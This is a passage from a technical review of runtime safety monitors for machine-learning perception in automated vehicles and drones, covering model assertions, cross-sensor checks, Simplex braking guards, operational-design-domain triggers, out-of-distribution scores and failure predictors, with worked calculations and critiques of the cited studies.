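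In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) propose writing such rules as short functions called model assertions. Each assertion takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where zero means it found nothing wrong. The system can log the result or act on it, for example by switching off an autopilot. The size check fits this format, with the shortfall in the enlargement as its score.

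Researchers tested three assertions on a camera detector that identified vehicles in night-time street video. "Flicker" flags objects that disappear and return, "appear" flags objects that are present only briefly, and "multibox" flags three boxes that overlap heavily. Each took at most 60 lines of code. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen alarms from each assertion by hand and found that the detector had made a mistake in 96% of the flicker alarms, 88% of the appear alarms and all of the multibox alarms. With a sample of 50, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of correct alarms of about 94%. The test also did not measure how many of the detector's errors raised no alarm, which matters more for safety than the number of false alarms.

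Some of the errors Kang and colleagues found had higher confidence than about 94% of all boxes, so a monitor that looks only for low confidence would have missed them. The frame rate also limits such rules. The researchers did not use the flicker rule on the nuScenes driving dataset because its two frames per second were too few.

Logged alarms can also help improve the detector. When Kang and colleagues used assertions to choose which video frames to label, the detector reached a target accuracy with 40% fewer labels than when they chose frames at random. They also corrected some flicker errors automatically by filling in a missing box from neighbouring frames, and training on the corrected frames raised the detector's average precision from 34% to 50%. A size violation is harder to correct automatically because it does not reveal the vehicle's true size. Choosing frames by size violations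 would also leave out buses whose length the detector underestimates.

Balakrishnan and colleagues write their rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold at different times. Engineers write a rule, and the tool generates a program that checks it on each new frame. One rule requires any object detected away from the image edge with confidence above 0.8 to have been detected in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. Another requires at least 30% of the area of an object's box to overlap the same object's box in the previous frame.

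The PerceMon experiments ran both rules in the CARLA simulator with a camera detector and a tracker. Each rule took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects in view and about 0.6 milliseconds with ten. That is fast enough for a vehicle that processes ten frames per second, but the time grows exponentially with the number of objects that a rule relates to one another. A rule about single objects, such as a size limit, therefore takes much less time to check than one about groups. The more expressive language in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) can also require a lot of computation to monitor. The PerceMon experiments measured computing time, not how many detection errors the rules found.

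A bus that the detector predicts as 5.8 metres long in every frame can pass both of these rules, because its box appears consistently and overlaps the box from the previous frame. If the box jumped from the rear half of the bus to the front half, the overlap rule would raise an alarm. Rules about consistency over time can catch unstable errors like this, but they can't distinguish a stable error from a correct prediction.

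The behaviour of other road users can provide evidence that does not depend on the box. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents logical rules about how groups of vehicles behave. If at least two vehicles change lanes near the same place within 20 seconds, and no intersection explains it, the software infers an obstacle in the lane they left. If traffic is crossing an intersection from the side, it infers that the automated vehicle's own light is red. When a rule conflicts with the detector's output, the system follows the rule.

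In eight simulated recordings with traffic lights, the rules raised accuracy by 5 to 56 percentage points. In four recordings with a stopped vehicle in the road, the detector alone recognized the obstruction in 23% to 93% of frames, and the system with rules recognized it in all of them. The obstacle results are harder to interpret because every frame contained an obstruction, so a program that always reported one would also have scored 100%. All four recordings also contained the group lane change that the rule needs.

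Kimbrell and colleagues also tested a version that applies the rules only when the neural network is uncertain, which saves computation. The training data contained no animals, and in two recordings with animals on the road, the detector alone found none of them. The combined system found 29% in one recording and 33% in the other. A version that applies the rules only when the network is uncertain would miss the confident errors that Kang and colleagues found.

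A rule of this kind could help with a stopped bus whose front half lies outside its box. If the cars ahead all steer around the apparently free space, the software could infer that something is there. But the rule needs at least two other vehicles to have done so, so it does not help the first car to arrive. More direct evidence has to come from measuring the object itself. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) does this by comparing the radar points that a vehicle of the predicted size, position and heading should produce with those the radar receives.

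## Checking predicted sizes against other sensors

A second measurement can distinguish a 5.8-metre van from a bus that the detector predicts to be 5.8 metres long, but only if that measurement is usually right when the detector is wrong. If two detectors fail for the same reasons, they give the same wrong size, and a monitor that compares them raises no alarm.

### How independent the second source has to be

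Running the same detector on two computers protects against a hardware fault, but both copies contain the same errors in the algorithm. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, therefore favour systems that do the same job with different sensors or algorithms, such as satellite and inertial navigation. The benefit depends on how often the second system fails when the first one does:

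P(both fail) = P(first fails) · P(second fails, given that the first fails)

Suppose each of two detectors badly underestimates the size of one long vehicle in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both fail on the same vehicle once in 100 million vehicles. If the second detector fails in 5% of the cases where the first does, both fail once in 200,000, which is 500 times as often.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes that independent subsystems greatly reduce the amount of test data engineers need, and that correlated ones reduce it less. Showing that the correlation is low also takes data. In the example, engineers would need about 60 failures of the first detector, none shared by the second, to show with 95% confidence that the second fails in at most 5% of such cases. To find that many failures, they would have to label about 600,000 long vehicles. To show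 that the second detector fails no more often than usual when the first one fails, they would need about 300 million, the same number they would need to measure the joint failure rate directly. Engineers therefore have to rely partly on physical reasons why the two systems should fail in different situations.

### Comparing a predicted box with radar points

A physical model can check predicted sizes even without a second sensor. In *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier use such a model to check a neural network that predicts a vehicle's bounding box from radar points. The network and the model use the same radar measurement, so a radar fault affects both. But the model has not learned typical vehicle sizes, so it won't necessarily repeat the network's mistakes about them.

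For each radar frame, the software does the following:

1. Take the centre, length, width and heading of the predicted box, and work out which sides face the radar.
2. Divide a strip 30 centimetres deep along each side into cells of 10 by 10 centimetres.
3. Calculate how many radar points each cell should contain and how strong their reflections should be. Both depend on the distance and on the angle of the surface. Wheels produce extra points because their parts move at different speeds.
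4. Sort the measured points inside the box into the same cells.
5. Compare the expected and measured distributions of three features: the number of points, the strength of the reflections, and the distance of each cell from the centre of the measured points.
6. Repeat the calculation with the box turned by every whole number of degrees from −10 to +10, and keep the heading that fits best.

Step 5 uses the first-order Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand with a total mass of 1, this is the smallest average distance over which the sand must move to turn one heap into the other. For cells in a row, it is

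W₁(p, q) = h · Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

where h is the width of a cell, and P(i) and Q(i) are the running totals of p and q up to cell i. Suppose the model expects a quarter of the points in each of four cells, but the radar finds half of them in the first cell and half in the second. The running totals are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the expected points, and 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 for the measured ones. The differences add up to 1, so the distance is one cell width, or 10 centimetres.

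The experiment tested only the heading. Engert and colleagues recorded 92 runs of a single test vehicle indoors, with a stationary radar that had a range of 25 metres. On 1,192 test frames, the correction reduced the average heading error from 3.5 to 2.8 degrees and the share of errors of 5 degrees or more from 23.7% to 15.9%. At about 120 frames per run, the test data amount to only about ten runs, and neighbouring frames are similar, so the evidence is weaker than 1,192 independent frames would provide.

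A more accurate heading would help with the lidar proof, where limiting the heading error to 3 degrees allowed much larger size limits. This method does not come close to guaranteeing such a limit. After correction, 5% of heading errors were still above 9.4 degrees. Even when the researchers gave the software the true box, it turned the box by 3.4 degrees on average.

The same comparison could reveal some size errors. If the predicted side is 12 metres long but the measured points are spread evenly over only the first 6 metres, the two distributions are 3 metres apart. A box that is too short is harder to detect because the software ignores points outside it. When the box covers only the rear half of a bus, the points on that half may fit the model well. The wheels provide some evidence of the error because the model places a front axle near the front of the box, where the bus has none. Software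 could also look for points just beyond the box, but indirect reflections put points there even when the box is correct. If the radar is directly behind the bus, it may detect few points along the sides to compare.

The experiment used only one test vehicle, so the true size never changed and there are no figures for size errors. The score would also need changing before it could trigger an alarm. In every frame, the software rescales each of the three distances so that the best of the 21 headings gets 0 and the worst gets 1, which means a box of entirely the wrong size is scored on the same scale as a correct one. A size monitor would have to use the distances before rescaling, with a threshold tested on many different vehicles.

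### Comparing two learned detectors

Another approach is to run a camera detector and a lidar detector side by side. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a function monitor that compares the two lists of objects. It considers only objects within a region around the vehicle, and the size of that region depends on the vehicle's speed, steering angle and braking. Two objects match if they have the same class and if their distances, widths and heights differ by less than thresholds that engineers derive from a hazard analysis. Because the sensors deliver data at different rates, an object counts as a disagreement only if it still has no match after a time limit. At 72 km/h, a vehicle would travel 10 metres during a half-second limit.

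The monitor compares an object's width and height in the image, not its physical length. When a bus is side-on, its length appears as width in the image, so the comparison can reveal an error in length. When the bus is seen from behind, the monitor compares only the width and height of its rear, so it cannot detect such an error. The monitor also treats two empty lists of detections as agreement, so it raises no alarm for an object that both detectors miss.

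The prototype's two detectors were also less independent than one might expect from their sensors. Both used the same type of neural network, and the software took the distances for both lists from the lidar. An error in a lidar distance could therefore appear in both lists, and comparing them would not reveal it.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor in three scenes with a stationary one-eighth-scale model car. The monitor reported a disagreement when only one detector found a wooden figure inside the region, and agreement when the figure stood outside the region or when both detectors found a traffic light inside it. These are the intended results, but three prepared scenes cannot show how often the monitor would miss an error or raise a false alarm.

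*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) makes the function monitor part of a larger architecture. Several learned detectors run at once, and a majority must confirm each object in the region before the software uses it. A second monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data, and a simpler lidar method without machine learning serves as a fallback. Remote operators can also intervene.

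Majority voting works badly when most of the detectors share an error. If two of three detectors underestimate the size of a bus, the vote rejects the only correct box. Keeping a box that contains all three would be more likely to cover the whole bus, but would cause more unnecessary braking. Cheng's non-max-inclusion does something similar for a single detector. The fallback also reintroduces an assumption about size, because it recognizes vehicles and pedestrians by applying fixed size limits to clusters of lidar points.

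Aslam and colleagues tried the architecture on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. They put a box on the road with a poster of a car on it. The camera detector classified the box as a truck, while the lidar detector assigned it no vehicle class. The function monitor reported the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. Two detectors that disagree cannot form a majority, so the test did not show whether voting gives the right answer. The researchers also left the switch to the fallback for later tests.

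### A simple detector with known limits

The second detector can check a predicted size without measuring the vehicle's size. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues argue that to avoid a collision, software needs only the distance to the nearest point of an obstacle and the stretch of road it blocks, not the obstacle's class or full length. If the predicted box is too small for a bus, laser points on the part of the bus outside the box could be enough to reveal the error.

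They analysed Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm that involves no learning. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so at each moment it measures a column of points. The algorithm calculates the slope between each point and the next, starting from the bottom of the column. On flat ground the slope is zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one step to the next, the algorithm classifies the new point, and all points above it in the column, as an obstacle.

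The algorithm always detects a vertical obstacle on flat ground if two neighbouring beams hit it. The slope is 0 degrees on the ground, α between the last ground point and the first point on the obstacle, and 90 degrees between the two points on the obstacle. The two changes in slope, α and 90 − α, add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, far above the 10-degree threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if α exceeds 10 degrees.

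From this, Bansal and colleagues calculate the minimum height at which an obstacle is certain to be detected at each distance. For the lidar in the Waymo dataset, it is below half a metre everywhere within 75 metres in the cases they plotted. The result depends on several conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid produces a measurement. Fog, rain, dust and very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can prevent this.
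- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam hits the ground in front of the obstacle. The roof lidar's first ground point is 6.7 metres away, so closer obstacles need another sensor.
- The surface of the obstacle rises by more than 10 degrees. A shallow loading ramp could count as ground.

The basic calculation also assumes flat ground and exact distances. The researchers derive separate formulas for slopes that begin between the vehicle and the obstacle, for obstacles raised off the ground, and for measurement noise.

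The safety argument now assumes a minimum obstacle height instead of a maximum vehicle size. This is an improvement because engineers can work out from the geometry which objects the algorithm will miss and then confirm it on a test track. With a neural network, they would have to find those objects by trial.

A barrier arm shows how the geometry can fail. If the Waymo lidar's 64 beams were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams would be 11 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so at most one would hit an arm 10 centimetres thick and 1 metre above the road. The next beam down would reach the ground about 14 metres behind the arm. The slope between the two points is only about 4 degrees, so the algorithm would classify the arm as ground. Two beams are certain to hit the arm only within about 9 metres, and a car braking hard can stop in that distance only from about 40 km/h or less. *Synergistic Perception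 and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), which adapts the calculation to air taxis, explicitly requires the surfaces of obstacles to be too large to fit between the beams.

The side of a semi-trailer is much easier to detect. If it extends from 1.1 to 4 metres above the road, about ten beams hit it at 50 metres. This matters because, in two of the four fatal crashes that the researchers list from official investigations, the automated system had not detected a truck or semi-trailer in the car's path.

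Bansal and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, and an automatic comparison classed 7,402 of them as correctly detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to labels that were too large or misplaced and 10 to obstacles that the algorithm had split into several boxes, which left no missed obstacles. However, a detection needed to cover only 75% of the side facing the vehicle to count as correct. The test also left out bad weather, in which the first condition is most likely to fail.

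### Braking for what the learned detector misses

Perception Simplex uses this algorithm to guard a learned detector. The name comes from the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified component takes over when a more capable but less reliable one becomes unsafe. The software checks whether the learned detector's output covers each obstacle the simple detector finds. If an obstacle is not covered and the vehicle could hit it within the time needed to stop, the software brakes.

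This could catch a bus that extends far beyond its box, but a moderate size error might pass. With a required coverage of 75%, as in the Waymo test, the software would accept a 9-metre box on a 12-metre bus seen from the side. The proof does not settle such cases because it covers how the algorithm separates obstacles from the ground, but not how it then groups the points into objects. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that the learned detector misses. If the detector finds a deer, the software leaves the reaction to the main driving system, even if that system then hits the deer.

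Braking prevents a collision only if the vehicle is slow enough. Bansal and colleagues derive the maximum safe speed from the braking deceleration a, the computing delay L and the available stopping distance D:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the simulation, the rear of a car was 0.75 metres high, and the simple detector was certain to find it from about 21 metres away. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the maximum safe speed was 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. If a wet road halved the deceleration, the maximum safe speed would fall to about 45 km/h. The calculation left a margin of only 10 centimetres, but the Waymo test allowed distances to be overestimated by up to 10 centimetres plus 5% of the distance, or about 1.15 metres at this range. A designer who relied on both results would need a larger margin.

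The researchers simulated 2,400 approaches to a vehicle in the car's path, including a set in which they removed that vehicle from the learned detector's output. Up to the safe speed, the results in this set matched those of a car that braked from the start, the best that braking can achieve. Above that speed there were more collisions. The guarantee applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a car that pulls out from a side road.

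### Using learned outputs without losing the guarantee

Perception Simplex can stop a vehicle for an obstacle in the next lane because its simple detector has no information about where the lanes are. The main driving system has that information, but safety standards generally keep unverified learned outputs out of the component that guards against their errors. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a class of outputs that the safety software may use.

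They draw the driving system as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that an error in the first can spread to the second. The safety software may use a learned function if no path of arrows connects it with the obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection can meet this condition. If only the obstacle detector fails, the lane information is still correct, and the guarantee holds. The safety software must not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as image preprocessing, because a single error there could disable both the detector and the safety software.

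With the lane information, the software brakes for a missed obstacle in its own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest. The researchers tested this in the CARLA simulator, with ten runs per system and situation:

| System | Collisions with a missed obstacle in the same lane | Routes completed with a missed obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
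| Learned driving system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Information can also flow the other way, from the safety software to the planner. The software can send the missed obstacle's location and request a new path instead of braking at once. It accepts the new path if that path meets the safety constraints and brakes otherwise. In a separate simulation with a different driving system, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs that had a missed obstacle in its lane. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both directions together.

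Despite this gain, Synergistic Simplex is more likely than Perception Simplex to allow an accident when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident 10% of the time, an unguarded missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time, and a lane error disables the Synergistic Simplex guard half the time. When both functions fail, the paper's formulas then give an accident probability of 10% with Perception Simplex, about 51% with Synergistic Simplex and 91% without a guard.

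Such joint failures may be common, because the condition on the graph rules out a path between the two functions but not a shared cause. In the CARLA tests, one neural network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Glare or an unfamiliar scene could corrupt both outputs even though neither is computed from the other. The researchers did not test this, because they assumed that lane detection was correct and the sensors worked.

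### Objects that every channel misses

Different sensors can also miss the same object for different reasons. Aslam and colleagues recall a fatal crash in 2016 in which neither the driver nor Tesla's Autopilot recognized the white side of a lorry against a bright sky. Radar does not depend on that contrast. However, a radar with its antennas in a single row, like those in the heading experiment, measures horizontal direction but not height, so it cannot distinguish the side of a trailer from a sign gantry above the road. If engineers set the software to ignore such reflections to prevent needless braking, the radar channel misses the trailer too.

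Camera and lidar detectors trained on the same labels can agree on a size that is too small. Suppose a steel beam 10 centimetres thick sticks out sideways from a lorry, 1 metre above the road, and that annotators usually draw the box around the lorry's body. Both detectors will tend to leave the beam out, and the function monitor will register agreement. Depth Clustering does not depend on labels, but the beam has the same height and thickness as the barrier arm, so the algorithm may classify it as ground until the car is about 9 metres away. A test with randomly chosen traffic would rarely include such a load. Engineers can find this failure sooner by listing the objects each channel is likely to miss, then placing those that appear on every list in front of the vehicle on a test track.

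## Checking that the input conditions are the assumed ones

Comparing sensors does not show whether the vehicle is still in the conditions that its safety argument assumes, such as the daylight and at most light rain of the five-node argument. Software can check these conditions in three ways:

| Method | Signal | Alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit limits | Measured height, speed, light or visibility | A measurement leaves its permitted range | Some conditions have no sensor, and the limits may not match those of the detector |
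| Unfamiliarity score | The image | The score exceeds a value set from training images | The detector can be wrong about familiar images and right about unfamiliar ones |
| Failure prediction | The detector's internal activations, the image or measured conditions | The predicted risk of an error exceeds a threshold | The predictor learned from past errors and may not recognize new ones |

### From a written limit to a rule

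*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a German Aerospace Center drone that simulated an air taxi. Before landing, a learned detector searches the camera image for people on the landing pad. The researchers limited the detector to heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 m/s and camera tilts of up to 10 degrees. People cover fewer pixels at greater heights, speed can blur the image, and tilt changes how a person looks from above. The researchers based these limits on the available training data and engineering judgement, so the detector may still work at 55 metres or already fail at 45.

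The drone may fly at any height up to 100 metres, but the detector's domain excludes heights below 20 metres. The drone therefore leaves that domain during every landing, and it has to finish searching for people before then or use another method.

Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, translate such limits into a monitor in four steps:

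1. An engineer enters the conditions and their limits in a modelling tool, which exports them as a structured text file. For height, the file contains the limits of 20 and 50 metres and warning levels at 25 and 45 metres.
2. The engineer matches each condition by hand with a column in the drone's data, such as "alt" for height.
3. A program turns every limit into a trigger in RTLola, a language for checking streams of measurements.
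4. The RTLola software evaluates the triggers on recorded data or, in a future system, during flight.

In simplified form, the two height limits become:

trigger alt < 200 "too low"

trigger alt > 230 "too high"

The numbers are 180 metres higher than the original limits because the drone reports its height above sea level, not above the ground. It also reports in millimetres, so the engineer has to convert the unit. A drone 30 metres above the ground reports 210,000, so without the conversion the upper trigger would fire throughout the flight.

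An error in the ground height is harder to notice. If the landing pad is 15 metres lower than the engineer assumed, the monitor accepts real heights of up to 65 metres. The researchers also suggest using the flight's first measurement as zero, but this causes the same error if the drone takes off from a roof 15 metres above the pad.

In tests, the triggers found violations both in logs from real drone flights and in simulated flights in which a script steered an airliner beyond its limits. These tests check the translation, but they can't show whether the detector is reliable between 20 and 50 metres.

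Other conditions are harder to turn into a trigger. Engineers can define "light rain" by a maximum droplet size and rainfall rate, but the vehicle needs sensors for both. Cloudiness or an "urban environment" may require several sensors or outside data. Torens and colleagues conclude that the learned component cannot be used safely if no working sensor can determine a condition. The monitor should therefore treat a missing measurement as a violation.

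### Conditions that interact or remain uncertain

A detector may work in rain at low speed but not at high speed. The European aviation regulator's definition of an ODD therefore allows the range of one condition to depend on another. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) models such dependencies for a self-parking car. It starts with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and traces the conditions that could contribute to it, including fog, rain, lighting, the angle of the sun and speed.

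A Bayesian network then connects these conditions. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables influencing it. The network also includes how well the training data cover the relevant situations and how much the detector's output varies when parts of the detector are randomly switched off. During driving, the software enters the observed conditions into the network and calculates how much confidence to place in the detector.

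A network like this can also handle an uncertain measurement. Suppose the sensors indicate an 80% chance of rain, and the detector works correctly in 90% of rainy situations and 98% of dry ones. The detector's expected reliability is 0.8 · 0.90 + 0.2 · 0.98, or about 92%. A fixed limit would require the software to decide first whether it is raining.

The result depends on the probabilities in the tables, which experts initially supply and simulation data can refine. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the calculation in the CARLA simulator with changing weather but did not compare the confidence values with the detector's actual errors.

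They also learned limits automatically from simulation runs, but some of the published rules contradict each other. For the same light and sun conditions, one rule excludes every speed above 43.8 km/h, while another permits speeds above 56.6 km/h if less than 1.84 centimetres of rain falls per hour. In heavier rain, the rules permit these higher speeds when visibility is at most 2.6 kilometres but forbid them when it is better. Engineers would have to correct such rules before a monitor could use them.

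### Scoring unfamiliar images

Explicit limits cover only the conditions engineers thought to write down. An out-of-distribution score instead measures how much an image differs from the training images. A simple version uses the image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy (how irregular the pixel values are).

Dario and colleagues built such a monitor for a detector that finds runways during landing. They fitted a distribution to each of the four properties over the training images and set limits that exclude the most extreme values, for example the most extreme 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any property is outside its limits. At 1% per property, it would reject up to 4% of images just like those in the training data, or up to 24 a minute at ten images per second.

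The researchers combined a monitor that checks whether an image resembles the training data with explicit limits on the aircraft's position and attitude. Their dataset contained no weather information, so the limits could not cover fog. When they added artificial fog, blur or noise to the test images, the position data stayed the same and only monitors that use the image could react. About 36% of the original training images were outside the position and attitude limits. If the researchers had kept those images for training, the image monitor would have treated similar ones as familiar even though they violate the operational design domain.

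SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency brake for which Borg and colleagues published a safety case, uses a neural network called an autoencoder. The network compresses an image to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of its original size, and tries to reconstruct the image from them. Because it learned to do this on training images, it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original values x and the reconstructed values x′:

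score = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

SMIRK rejects an image as unfamiliar if the score exceeds 0.004. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.06 per pixel. Borg and colleagues chose the threshold so that the number of rejected validation images roughly equalled the number of known outliers. The number of ordinary images the monitor wrongly rejects is therefore close to the number of outliers it wrongly accepts, but both numbers can be large.

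The outliers were simple shapes, such as a cylinder or a cube, that crossed the road in a simulator. SMIRK should not brake for them, so it ignores a detection if the autoencoder gives it too high an outlier score. But a pedestrian who looks different from those in the development data can also score too high, and the monitor then prevents necessary braking. The development data contained only three of the eight simulated pedestrians, and the child and the construction worker appeared only in the final test data.

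Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps ignoring that object, whatever later images contain. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 50 images and each image has a 0.1% chance of causing a wrong rejection. If these errors are independent, the chance that SMIRK ends up ignoring the pedestrian is about 5%. SMIRK does not apply the check within 10 metres, where the scores are highly unreliable, but it still ignores objects it rejected earlier.

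An average over a whole image can also hide a small object. If an unfamiliar object covers 1% of the image and the reconstruction is wrong by 0.3 at each of the object's pixels, the object adds only 0.0009 to the mean squared error, below a threshold of 0.004.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong outputs

Even a perfect unfamiliarity score would be only a rough guide to the detector's errors.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran YOLOv8, an object detector for camera images, on 2,693 everyday photographs from the public COCO collection. The detector found 64.3% of the 10,777 people in them. A useful monitor should reject the images in which the detector missed someone, so that the share of people found rises among the remaining images.

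Three established out-of-distribution methods raised it only to 65.1% to 65.5%. Their AUROC was 0.53 to 0.54, barely above the 0.5 that guessing would achieve. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen image with an error than to a randomly chosen image without one. On photographs like those in the training data, unfamiliarity was almost useless for finding the detector's mistakes.

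An unfamiliarity score was more useful when the images changed drastically. On sketches, the detector alone found only 24.9% of people, but it found 34.1% in the images that one of the out-of-distribution methods accepted. An unfamiliarity score is therefore better suited to detecting a major change in conditions than to finding individual errors in normal traffic.

### Predicting the detector's errors

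Engineers can also train a second model to recognize when the detector is likely to fail. They run the detector on labelled images, record where it makes mistakes, and use these results as the second model's training data.

Zimmermann and colleagues built a monitor, KGFP, to flag when a detector misses people. It compares the detector's internal activations with a representation of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It converts both into lists of 64 numbers and measures the angle between them. Training makes the angle small when the detector finds everyone and large when it misses someone. Two unrelated lists of this length are usually almost at right angles, so a completely new kind of image should produce a large angle and raise an alarm by default.

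The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of the validation images on which the detector had made no such mistake. On the COCO test photographs, the share of people found rose from 64.3% to 84.5% when only the accepted images were counted, and the AUROC was 0.93. A model that used only DINO's description reached 69.1%, which suggests that the detector's own activations matter.

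The monitor was much less effective on new kinds of images. It raised the share from 29.1% to 34.2% on average across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. In the bad-weather images, which are the most relevant to driving, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new visual domains as well, but its results do not support that figure.

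The monitor also learned from the detector's mistakes on images from the detector's own training data. A detector usually makes fewer mistakes on these images than on new ones, so those mistakes are a poor sample of the errors to expect in use. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, avoided this by collecting errors on images held back from the detector's training. Their monitor uses activations from four layers of the detector and learns how much weight to give each layer. They tested it with two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger driving dataset with more varied weather and light. The table compares it with a simpler monitor that uses only the last layer.

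| Detector and dataset | AUROC, last layer / four layers | Images with errors that the monitor missed, last layer / four layers |
|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.89 / 0.91 | 6% / 21% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.79 / 0.84 | 20% / 20% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.77 / 0.80 | 33% / 13% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.70 / 0.72 | 4% / 3% |

The new monitor had a higher AUROC than the simpler monitor and two other baselines in every case. But with DETR on KITTI, it missed more than three times as many images with errors as the simpler monitor did. This can happen because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while a vehicle has to use one. In the last row, the miss rate is low, but the reported scores imply that about 31% of the monitor's alarms were false.

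Both studies count an object as missed only if every predicted box has an IoU below 0.5 with its label, so their monitors learn to accept a box that covers just 60% of a bus. To predict containment failures, engineers would have to label an image as an error whenever an enlarged box does not cover its object.

A failure predictor can also work from the image alone. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, deliberately degraded images to find out when a model becomes unreliable. They used 4,110 images of German speed-limit signs and a network that classified 98% of them correctly. They added haze by mixing each pixel x with a haze colour C:

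x′ = (1 − ε) · x + ε · C

At ε = 0.4, for example, the contrast between any two pixels falls by 40%. Five levels of haze combined with five levels of blur gave 25 versions of the dataset. The researchers measured the network's accuracy on each version and assigned it a response:

| Accuracy on the degraded dataset | Response | Number of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | Normal operation | 15 |
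| 40% to 70% | Limited top speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Stop automated driving | 3 |

Vardal and colleagues then trained a second network to choose the response from a single image, and it was right for 92% of test images. They give no baseline, but always choosing "normal operation" would have been right for 60%. They also split the images at random after degrading them, so different versions of the same sign appeared in both the training and the test data. The 92% is therefore weak evidence of how well the network would handle new signs. Real fog may also not look like a uniform layer of colour. Finally, the network classifies signs already cropped from the image, whereas an object detector has to find them first.

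Unlike an unfamiliarity score, this monitor can learn to ignore haze that does little harm. However, its labels describe whole datasets, so an image in thick haze is labelled as one where the vehicle should stop, even if the network reads the sign correctly. The monitor therefore estimates the risk in such conditions, not whether a particular output is wrong.

### Safety gain and availability cost

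Detection rates do not show how much a monitor helps the vehicle. A missed car behind a fence and a missed car in the vehicle's path both count as one error, but only the second is likely to cause a crash. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore score what happens after an output. Each input receives a safety score S and a mission score M, and engineers average three differences over the test data:

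safety gain = average of (S with the monitor − S without it)

remaining hazard = average of (S with a perfect detector − S with the monitor)

availability cost = average of (M without the monitor − M with it)

The safety gain and the remaining hazard add up to the hazard of the detector without a monitor. In the simplest version, S is 0 if the detector makes an error and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. M is 0 if the monitor raises an alarm when there is no error, and 1 otherwise. Dario and colleagues adapted the scores to single images, counting an image as an error if the detector misses even one runway or reports one that isn't there.

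A monitor's measured performance can depend heavily on which errors are counted. Suppose a detector makes errors on 1,000 of 10,000 images. In 950 of them, it misses a distant or parked car that does not affect the vehicle. In the other 50, it draws too short a box around a bus in the vehicle's path. The monitor detects 890 of the harmless errors but only 10 of the dangerous ones, because the images of buses look normal. It also raises a false alarm on 450 of the 9,000 images without errors. The monitor is good by the usual figures, with 90% of errors detected and a false alarm rate of 5%, but it detects only 20% of the dangerous errors.

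| Measure | All errors count | Only dangerous errors count |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard without the monitor | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| Safety gain | 0.090 | 0.001 |
| Remaining hazard | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Availability cost | 0.045 | 0.134 |

The monitor removes only a fifth of the real hazard. Its alarms about harmless errors are now unnecessary interruptions, so the availability cost triples.

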